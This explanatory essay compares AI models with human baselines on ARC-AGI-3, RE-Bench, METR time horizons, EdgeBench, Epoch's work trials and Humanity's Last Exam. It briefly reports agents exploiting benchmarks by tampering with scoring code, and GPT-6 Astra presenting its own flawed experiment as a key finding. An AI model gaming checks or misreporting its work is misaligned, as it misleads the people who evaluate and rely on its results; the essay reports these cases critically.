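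ARC Prize now publishes results with both the standard harness and the provider adapter. It keeps the standard harness because the harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to win under those conditions. That belief is a view of what general intelligence should include, and it can't be tested with benchmark scores. But the standard harness handicaps some models more than others. The adapter added 48 points to Gemini 4 Argon's score and 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, although GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score with the adapter.

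The harness explains much of the lag but not all of it. On the public games, Sol trailed the average tester by 35 points with the standard harness, and OpenAI's two settings closed 25 points of that gap. The other ten points may reflect a lack of ability or of some other support. Models also improved without the adapter. The best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December.

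ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people even when they won, but newer models tended to play about as efficiently as people once they understood a game. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

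### Time from launch to human level

With each version of ARC-AGI, models reached the average person's level sooner after the benchmark's launch. For that level, the table uses the estimate of 53% or lower on ARC-AGI-2 and OpenAI's estimate of 48% on ARC-AGI-3.

| Version | Launch | First model at about the average person's level | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | o3-preview, December 2024 | 5 years 1 month |
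| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | just over 5 months |

The harness dispute hardly affects this comparison. Astra scored above 48% with either harness, and it did so on harder games than the ones used for that estimate. On ARC-AGI-2, using ARC Prize's average of 60% would not change the month either, because Poetiq's system scored 75% that December.

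The harness matters much more at the top of the human range. Astra had nearly matched the 100% reference by September with the adapter, but no model had done so by December with the standard harness. It's unclear whether the models of March 2026 were below the human range. Several testers failed to complete a single level of a game, so the weakest people might score close to zero across the whole set.

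As with GPQA Diamond, the later waits were shorter partly because models were already more capable when the tests appeared. ARC Prize also designed each new version around the weaknesses of current models, which partly explains the near-zero scores at launch. Comparing the dates when models reached the average person's level removes the effect of launch dates. Models reached that level on ARC-AGI-2 about 12 months after they did on ARC-AGI-1, and on ARC-AGI-3 about nine months later. The change from 12 months to nine is much smaller than the fall from five years to five months, and two intervals are too few to establish that progress is speeding up.

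## Research engineering: AI ahead on short budgets, people ahead on long ones

In research engineering, the work of building and improving machine-learning systems, how AI models compare with people depends partly on how long both have to work. METR showed this with RE-Bench, published in November 2024. When human experts and the best AI agents each had two hours for a task, the agents scored about four times as high. With eight hours the agents scored slightly below the experts, and with 32 hours they scored half as high.

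### How RE-Bench compares people and agents

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, in which better solutions earn higher scores. One example is writing a Triton kernel, a short program that makes a graphics chip carry out one calculation, where a faster version may always be possible. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of that year's AI Index, reports that agents already matched experts at writing these kernels, and did so faster and at lower cost.

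METR's 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, or about ten per task. This is a much firmer human baseline than the six students on MATH. METR then compared experts and agents with the same time budget, meaning the total working time on a task across one or more attempts.

Every human attempt lasted eight hours, so the 32-hour human result must combine four attempts, mostly by different people. METR used best-of-k scoring, which counts only the best of k separate attempts. An agent can divide 32 hours in many more ways, from 64 half-hour runs to four eight-hour runs. It can't make a single 32-hour run because RE-Bench limits each run to eight hours, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

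An invented example shows how agents can be ahead on a short budget and behind on a long one. Suppose that scores on a task go from 0 to 1, and that an agent works in half-hour runs, each equally likely to score 0.1 or 0.4. An expert has only 0.1 after two hours. After eight hours, one expert in three has found a much better approach and scores 0.9, while the other two score 0.2. The average best scores are then:

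| Total hours | Agent's runs | Agent's best score | Experts' attempts | Experts' best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.38 | 1, stopped early | 0.10 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 64 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.76 |

The agent is far ahead at two hours because four short runs nearly always include a good one. After that it gains almost nothing, since no run scores above 0.4. The experts keep gaining because there is an 80% chance that at least one of the four finds the better approach.

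The agent could instead spend its 32 hours on four long runs. This would work better if it kept finding new ideas after the first half hour, and worse if it spent the rest of each run refining a poor first idea. Testers have to decide how to divide the time, and a bad choice makes the agent look weaker than it is.

Best-of-k also requires a way to tell which attempt is best. If attempts are scored automatically, a computer can pick the best of 64 runs with almost no extra work. Otherwise, somebody has to read all 64 or trust the agent to choose.

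### A human range for each time budget

The same agent can therefore be above the human range at one time budget and within it at another, so a human range for research engineering means little without a time budget. In the invented example, the agent beats every expert at two hours. At eight hours it beats two experts in three but scores slightly below their average, which puts it within the human range.

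Agents do well on short budgets mainly because they are fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, because they often write working code in one go and have less to look up. An expert has to spend part of a two-hour budget reading the instructions and the existing code. Over eight hours, that reading takes up a smaller share of the time, and good ideas matter more.

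The human lead at 32 hours also partly reflects differences among the experts. Agents scored nearly as much as the average expert at eight hours, and more attempts can't have lowered their best score. The experts scored twice as much as the agents at 32 hours, so the best of four expert attempts must have scored nearly twice the average or more. This is some evidence that the human range on this kind of work is wide, even among experts, but weaker evidence about what one expert would achieve with four times as long.

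Another fair comparison would give people and agents equal budgets in money instead of hours. Agents cost less per hour, so they would get many more runs. That would help an agent that occasionally has a very good run, but not the agent in the example, which can't get past 0.4 with more runs.

The narrow-range claim doesn't specify a time budget, but how the agents of 2024 compared with human experts depended on it. They were above the average expert at two hours, just below that level at eight hours, and far below the best of four experts at 32 hours.

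### Success rates after 2024

Later models did much better on RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles success rates from METR's logs of individual runs. The dates below are the models' release dates.

| Release | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 0% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 9.2% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 19.3% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.2% |
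| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 35.0% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 25.0% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4% |

These rates aren't comparable with the 2024 scores because they measure how often a run reached a cut-off score, which Stanford AIMS Lab doesn't give. If the cut-off is what a typical expert achieves in eight hours, Opus 4.6 reached expert level in 97% of runs, but a lower cut-off would make that rate less impressive.

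A cut-off can also make progress look more sudden than it was. If a model always scores just below the cut-off, a slight improvement can raise its success rate from 0% to 100%. The rise from GPT-4o's 0% to Opus 4.6's 97% took 21 months, about as long as models took to pass the experts on GPQA Diamond, but it may reflect a smaller improvement in the underlying scores.

Some successes may also have been exploits, in which an agent raises its score without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the scoring code. When METR calculates time horizons, software and staff flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR corrects the scores where necessary. Stanford AIMS Lab took its figures from the logs METR released for those calculations, so the figures probably include the corrections, but the lab doesn't confirm this.

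Surprisingly, OpenAI's newer models did worse than GPT-5. Chance may explain much of the difference. METR normally makes six runs per task, or 42 across the seven tasks, so each extra failure lowers a model's score by more than two points. Differences in harness and corrections for exploits may also have contributed. Chance is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 may well outperform the experts of 2024 on every budget, but its success rate can't show this. The success rate is the share of single runs that were good enough, while the experts' 32-hour result was the best of four attempts. A model could be good enough in nearly every run and still never match the best of four expert attempts.

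### How METR measures time horizons

METR now uses the RE-Bench tasks mainly as part of a larger set for estimating time horizons, the task lengths at which it expects agents to succeed half the time.

The calculation begins with people. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary one. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results. One way of writing such a curve is

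P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β were 1 and the horizon two hours, the agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

These figures are averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length therefore only weakly predicts whether a particular agent can do it.

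A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long the agent works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long run may only mean that the agent made many mistakes. A time horizon also differs from the time budgets in RE-Bench, which measures how good a result an agent gets in a given time. An agent could fail most tasks that take people eight hours and still produce better work than people when both have two hours.

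Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. By the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be around 24 hours by the end of the year. The next month, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative.

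### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. That is still few tasks for estimating the task length at which a strong agent fails half the time. If an agent succeeds on nearly every task, that length may exceed the longest tasks in the set, and the estimate then depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The human times are also least reliable for long tasks, because METR more often had to estimate them.

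As a result, technical choices that hardly affect the estimates for weaker models can change those for the best models a lot. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but individual horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that people often fail. The growth rate could still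 be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, since the times for those tasks would then be too short for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

Doubling a horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of improvement, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to take any smooth shape. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The early growth in horizons probably exaggerates how much models improved.

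### Tasks that take people days

In November 2026 METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than its earlier ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the report on the new tasks, describes progress as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, compared with about seven months since 2019.

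In 2024, experts scored twice as much as agents on a 32-hour budget. The old explanation that agents run out of ideas after an hour or two is hard to maintain for a model that often completes tasks that take people a working week, which is longer than that budget. However, METR's horizon tasks count only success or failure, so these results don't show that agents have overtaken experts on such a budget.

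*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance, directly measures how much agents improve with more time. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. The recorded human effort averages 57.2 hours per task, with a maximum of 320. Agents can test their work locally as often as they like and submit it to a separate judge that runs hidden checks and returns feedback. The score is the best result so far, so it never falls as a run continues.

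Scores on single tasks rise unevenly, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, they closely follow the curve

S(t) = S<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (t<sub>mid</sub>/t)<sup>β</sup>)

where S is the score after working time t, S<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling that the agent approaches, t<sub>mid</sub> is the time it takes to reach half that ceiling, and β sets the steepness. This curve fitted all five models tested over 12 hours, and a curve of the same form fitted smaller groups of tasks over 28 and 72 hours.

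ByteDance also found that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. Faster learning raises scores more on short budgets than on long ones. In another invented example, an agent has a ceiling of 60 points, β is 1, and it reaches half its ceiling in an hour. It scores 30 after one hour and about 55 after twelve. A new agent with the same ceiling that learns twice as fast scores 40 after one hour but only about 58 after twelve. To catch up with people on long budgets, agents need higher ceilings as well as faster learning.

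A result from EdgeBench suggests that agents now use long runs better than the agent in the first example did. Agents did better when they continued from earlier experience than when they restarted several times independently. Case studies show agents turning feedback from many failed experiments into a few lasting gains, which they cannot do if they divide their budget into separate attempts and keep only the best one.

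*Avalon-M1* (2026) compared a single agent with agents that could hire others, on 49 of EdgeBench's public tasks, after dropping tasks with exploits or faults. The single agent was ahead at first because the teams had to hire and plan. The teams overtook it after about 24 minutes, but the differences were still small after 12 hours, when the teams with two and four hires scored 0.192 and 0.198, compared with 0.185 for the single agent. According to the fitted curve, the single agent had reached half its ceiling after 18 minutes, so nearly 12 more hours could at most double its score. This pattern looks much more like that of the agents of 2024, which did most of their useful work early.

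EdgeBench's main comparisons are between agents, so they don't show whether people would still be ahead after 12 or 72 hours. The average expert working time of 57.2 hours indicates that the tasks are large, but it doesn't measure how well experts perform on them.

### Research and office work without an automatic score

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below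 the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably a design can be acceptable without being one that a researcher would use.

OpenAI has reported both successes and failures in automating its own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. In November, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI found that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

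The two announcements are compatible. An agent may complete some tasks that take several days when a researcher defines the work and corrects mistakes along the way, yet fail more than half of much shorter tasks when nobody helps. The 46% figure also has no human baseline. Some research tasks fail because the idea was bad, so a human researcher working alone might not have completed every task either.

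Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. An extrapolation to the best models of September 2026 predicts that agents will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are 26.7 hours long, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. When the estimates compared are for the same models, the ratio is still 33.

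This comparison has weaknesses. Naam's long horizons are extrapolations from a general index of AI capabilities, not METR measurements. The 80% success threshold is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, as Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible or badly specified, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Still, it would take a lot of impossible tasks to explain why agents manage hours of benchmark work but only minutes of office work. Naam is probably right that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because those are the ones a computer can grade.

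The research group Epoch AI avoided this problem by having people grade agents on work its staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the agents by the same criteria as employees. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the agent. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

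That doesn't mean AI was 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experiment with that mistake is wrong even if it meets every other criterion.

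*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre but not that of an employee, so they were within the human range on that task.

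The models' weaknesses in Epoch's research tasks also help explain why extra time may do agents little good without an automatic score. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work, and making 64 attempts helps little if an agent can't tell which is best.

### Whether grading explains the human advantage

These results suggest that agents have caught up with people on long tasks that a computer can score, and that people keep an advantage only where somebody judges the work as a whole. If so, the human lead on RE-Bench was temporary, and the remaining human advantage depends on judgement rather than on the time allowed.

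The best evidence for this reply comes from an experiment that graded the same code in two ways. METR (2025) gave agents 18 issues from two large open-source software projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve, and each came with automatic tests written by the person who originally solved it. The agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole contribution than when the tests alone decided. Harder tasks can't explain the drop, because the code was the same. Length doesn't explain it either, since the average issue took a maintainer only 1.3 hours. Maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, and they care about qualities that tests don't check.

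The reply also fits METR's 2026 results, since models did well on long tasks with clear success criteria and badly on judging arguments. It doesn't fit the original RE-Bench result from 2024, when experts had twice the agents' score at 32 hours and a computer did the scoring. People clearly had an advantage then that didn't depend on a human judge. Opus 4.6's success rate is strong but incomplete evidence that they have since lost it.

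OpenAI's coding results also seem to conflict with the reply, because agents failed three-quarters of the complex tasks even though a computer can measure whether inference code gives correct answers and how fast it runs. OpenAI may also have judged other qualities. Without a human baseline, the failures could mean that people are ahead or only that the tasks are very hard for human engineers too. EdgeBench leaves the same doubt about automatically scored work that takes people weeks.

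Human graders do not always rate people's work above AI's. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Humans also graded the two Claude models that matched a contractor.

Apart from grading, Epoch's employees also have the advantage of knowing the organisation's earlier work, its readers and its unwritten preferences, which a model has to learn from files and examples. METR's paid experts have little such background, and METR compares them with new hires or freelancers. Models may therefore have long time horizons in METR's results yet fail tasks at Epoch partly because METR compares them with outsiders and Epoch compares them with insiders. Epoch could test this by giving capable outsiders the same files as the models and grading all the work without knowing who did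 it. If the outsiders also fell short, the employee standard would reflect familiarity with Epoch as well as ability.

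## Humanity's Last Exam: a test beyond any one person

Epoch's staff had an advantage over models because they knew things that an outsider would have to learn. Humanity's Last Exam rewards specialised knowledge far more. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. A third asks which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 are closed, according to recent research on how medieval readers pronounced Hebrew. Few people, if any, could answer even these three of the exam's 2,500 questions unaided.

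The best AI models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam when it came out in January 2025 and above 60% by April 2026. It's hard to say whether they have been slow to reach human level, because nobody has measured how well people do on it.

### How the makers chose the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, built the exam with nearly 1,000 contributors from about 50 countries. They describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026). Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was included in the exam could also be a co-author of the paper.

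Contributors submitted each question with a short, definite answer and an explanation of the solution. Before human review, the makers' software tested the question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. Questions requiring an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. Multiple-choice questions went forward if at most one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed.

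Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that would defeat the models, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions. Contributors could change a question and try again, so the other 57,000 attempts were not all separate questions that models could answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions and narrowed them down to about 6,000. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions and kept some private to check later whether developers had tuned models to the public ones.

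The public exam had 3,000 questions at its release, according to Scale AI. The makers later cut it to 2,500. They paid readers to report errors. They also looked for questions that a model got right only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science for 10%, chemistry for 7% and engineering for 4%. Physics, the humanities and social sciences, and a mixed category each make up 9%. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and 14% include an image.

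### Why the first scores had to be low

The filter would have produced low scores at launch however capable the models were. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and a model can answer 900 of them. If the makers keep only the 100 it fails, the model will score about zero on the exam. A much weaker model that can answer only 100 questions will also score about zero on an exam made from the 900 it fails. The two exams differ in difficulty, but you can't tell from the low scores alone which model is better.

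Scores were slightly above zero because models don't answer consistently. Suppose a model always fails 900 of 1,000 questions and gets the other 100 right half the time. An exam made of the questions it missed on its first attempt would contain the 900 and about 50 of the others. On that exam, the model would get about 25 of those 50 right and score 2.6%. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, though its errors didn't necessarily follow this exact pattern. "Humanity's Last Exam" warns that small changes near zero are poor evidence of progress.

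Models that weren't used to filter the questions should have had an advantage, since nobody chose the questions to defeat them, but the evidence is mixed. The original preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reports 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which wasn't a filter model, and 8.0% for o1, the best filter model. DeepSeek R1 wasn't a filter model either, but it scored only 8.5% on the questions without images. Either R1 was weaker than o1 to begin with, or the two tended to fail on the same questions.

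The launch scores therefore don't show how far models were below experts. Comparing models with people at launch would also have been unfair to the models, because the makers did not remove questions that people could answer. Later scores are more informative because they measure how many questions newer models could answer that the models of 2024 could not.

### Scores with and without tools

Developers often let a model search the web and run code during the exam, which can raise its score a lot. The table lists those results separately.

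| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | – |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | – | 26.6% |
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | – | 64.7% |

Deep research is an OpenAI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Within weeks of the exam's launch, it more than tripled o1's score, and six months later GPT-5 without tools still scored slightly lower than deep research. But OpenAI tested deep research on an early version of the exam, before the makers removed questions that were easy to look up, so some of its lead may have come from those questions.

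The exam's questions and answers are public, so a model that searches the web may find the exam itself or a discussion of it. Developers can block the obvious sites, but they can't be sure of blocking every copy. Scores without tools can also be affected, because any model trained after January 2025 may have seen the questions.

Models also became better at recognising when they might be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam measured the typical gap between each model's stated confidence in its answers and how often it was right. The gap was 89 percentage points for GPT-4o and 50 for GPT-5. GPT-4o was therefore nearly certain of answers that were nearly always wrong, whereas a person who didn't know the subject would presumably have said so.

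Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives Deep Think's 48.4%, which Google reported without tools, as the highest score on 12 February 2026. If tools count, the result is less clear, because xAI had announced 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, but only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues didn't specify whether tools were allowed or whether image questions had to be included. On the full exam without tools, their forecast was too optimistic by at least six weeks, which is a small error given that the best model scored about 8% when they made it.

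### The 90% that nobody measured

The exam makers' papers report no human test scores, yet articles about the exam often claim that human experts score about 90%. An early example is Bronsdon (2025), *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam*, a blog post from Galileo, which sells software for evaluating AI. It attributes "nearly 90%" to graduate students in one place and to human experts in another, and cites the benchmark's research findings as the source. The post also contradicts itself about the models, putting the best ones below 30% in one passage and GPT-4 and Claude above 80% on the same questions in another.

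By February 2026, Live Science was reporting, without giving a source, that experts score around 90% in their own domains. That wording is more careful because it doesn't imply that one person could score 90% on the whole exam, but still no measurement supports the figure.

The number may have come from MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam with an estimated expert score of 89.8%. Dan Hendrycks worked on both exams, and articles about Humanity's Last Exam usually mention MMLU. This is only a guess, and even if it's right, the estimate doesn't carry over to Humanity's Last Exam, because MMLU's questions were much easier.

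Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam* makes a similar claim without giving a number: no single person could pass the exam, but an expert would easily answer the questions in their own niche. The part about experts is plausible if "niche" means something as narrow as the anatomy of hummingbird tails, but much less plausible if it means a whole field such as biology, since most biologists have never studied a hummingbird's tail.

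The makers came close to measuring a human baseline. Before the release, they had students from leading US universities work through two samples of 200 questions in full to find errors. The number these students got right at the first attempt would have been a baseline for strong students, though not for established experts. The makers published only how often people still disagreed with the official answer after discussing it, which was 15.4% in the second sample. The remaining 84.6% is not an expert score, because a student may fail to solve a question and still accept the answer once its author has explained it.

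### One generalist, one expert or a panel

Without measurements, the best anyone can do is estimate how different kinds of people would score.

An educated adult without specialist knowledge would have to guess on nearly everything. Guessing almost never works on exact-answer questions and has at most a 20% chance on the multiple-choice ones, which make up 24% of the exam, so a guesser would average just under 5%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored lower than this, because the filter had removed most of the questions on which their greater knowledge would have helped. o1 already scored above this level at launch.

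A specialist taking the whole exam would do better, and how much better depends mostly on their field. Mathematicians have a large advantage because 41% of the questions are in mathematics. The estimates below assume that specialists guess whenever they don't know the answer, and that multiple-choice questions are equally common in every subject.

| Person | Questions they know | Estimated score |
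|---|---|---|
| Generalist | none | 5% |
| Chemist | all of chemistry | 11% |
| Mathematician | half of mathematics | 24% |
| Mathematician | all of mathematics | 44% |

The last row is very generous, because the mathematics questions come from many branches and a specialist in one may not even understand the statement of a problem in another. But the estimates leave out knowledge of neighbouring subjects. A mathematician who also knew half of the physics and computer science would gain about nine more points. The estimates also assume no access to a library or the internet. Someone with a year and full internet access might do much better, though the makers tried to choose questions that can't simply be looked up.

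A panel of experts would score highest, but its score would depend on how finely it divided the subjects among its members. If eight experts each took one of the exam's broad categories and knew half the answers, they would score about 52%, including lucky guesses. If the panel had a specialist for each of the exam's hundred or more subjects, and each knew 80% of the answers, it would score about 81%. If every question went to the person who wrote it, the panel would score close to 100%, because the writers would already know the answers.

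GPQA Diamond's human baselines are panel scores too, but its questions counted only if experts agreed on the answer. Humanity's Last Exam accepts questions that even a contributor's close colleague might be unable to answer, because they are based on the contributor's own unpublished experiments.

### Wrong answers

According to Phan and colleagues, reviewers could skip fully checking a solution if it would take more than five minutes. That made it possible to review thousands of specialised questions, but it also let wrong answers through.

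The filter made this worse, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the official answer is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong official answers, and the models can answer four-fifths of the sound ones. The filter keeps the 1,900 sound questions that the models get wrong and all 500 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% of submissions to 21% of the exam, and it would rise further if the models could answer more of the sound questions.

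In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the biology and chemistry questions against published literature, using AI tools and human reviewers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

The exam's makers replied with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, so most of the gap between their result and FutureHouse's may come from how many reviewers have to object. They prefer to use several reviewers and let the question's author respond, because in several cases only one reviewer knew of the evidence that proved the answer right, such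 as a decades-old paper.

That is a good reason not to trust a single objection. But the one reviewer who knows the old paper could just as easily be the only one to notice that the answer is wrong, and a rule requiring more than one objection might then miss the error.

The makers also argued that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, which is a fair defense if the question says so. They added that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and so don't appear in the literature. That explains why outside reviewers can't confirm an answer, but it doesn't make the answer right. If only the contributor can check it, a model that gives a different answer may be wrong or may have found a mistake, and the exam can't show which.

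The largest correction so far comes from Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) went through all 2,500 questions with outside experts, AI models and their own reviewers. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on scores, and others fixed notation, so these counts don't mean that three-quarters of the exam was wrong. They left most humanities questions as uncertain because there was no reliable way to settle them.

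Still, wrong answers were common outside biology and chemistry too. Among the mathematics questions that the reviewers didn't accept unchanged, 37% had an invalid official answer. Wrong molecular masses made one chemistry question impossible to solve. Even some corrections are open to dispute. A computing question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often drafts would be accepted if both models were the same. The official answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips round numbers differently in different calculations. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, which is true in theory, but an engineer might defend the original.

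Correcting the exam raised every tested model's score. The table gives some of the results, all for questions without images.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Faulty questions before correction | Faulty questions after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
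| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

"Faulty" means that the reviewers changed the question or its answer. In the table, Gemini 3 Pro gained 30 points on these questions but only 7.8 on the whole exam. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the faulty ones make up about 26% of the exam. GPT-5.2's gains give the same share.

After correction, all four models did better on the formerly faulty questions than on the exam as a whole, possibly because some of those questions were fairly easy and had passed the filter only because their official answers were wrong. But the review may also have favored the models. The reviewers used AI models to check answers and suggest repairs, so they may have been more likely to notice errors where models' answers differed from the official ones, and to settle on answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions,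 which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

### The highest meaningful score

If a share *e* of the official answers is wrong, someone who answers every question correctly will score

highest meaningful score = 100% × (1 − *e*)

apart from any questions where the correct answer happens to match a faulty key. Dividing a model's score by (1 − *e*) gives a rough estimate of how many of the sound questions it answered.

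| Assumed error rate | Where the rate comes from | Highest meaningful score | Deep Think's 48.4% becomes | Mythos Preview's 64.7% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | FutureHouse's 29%, with no errors in other subjects | 95% | 51% | 68% |
| 15.4% | Makers' second sample | 85% | 57% | 76% |
| 26% | Share of questions that Alibaba's reviewers corrected | 74% | 65% | 87% |

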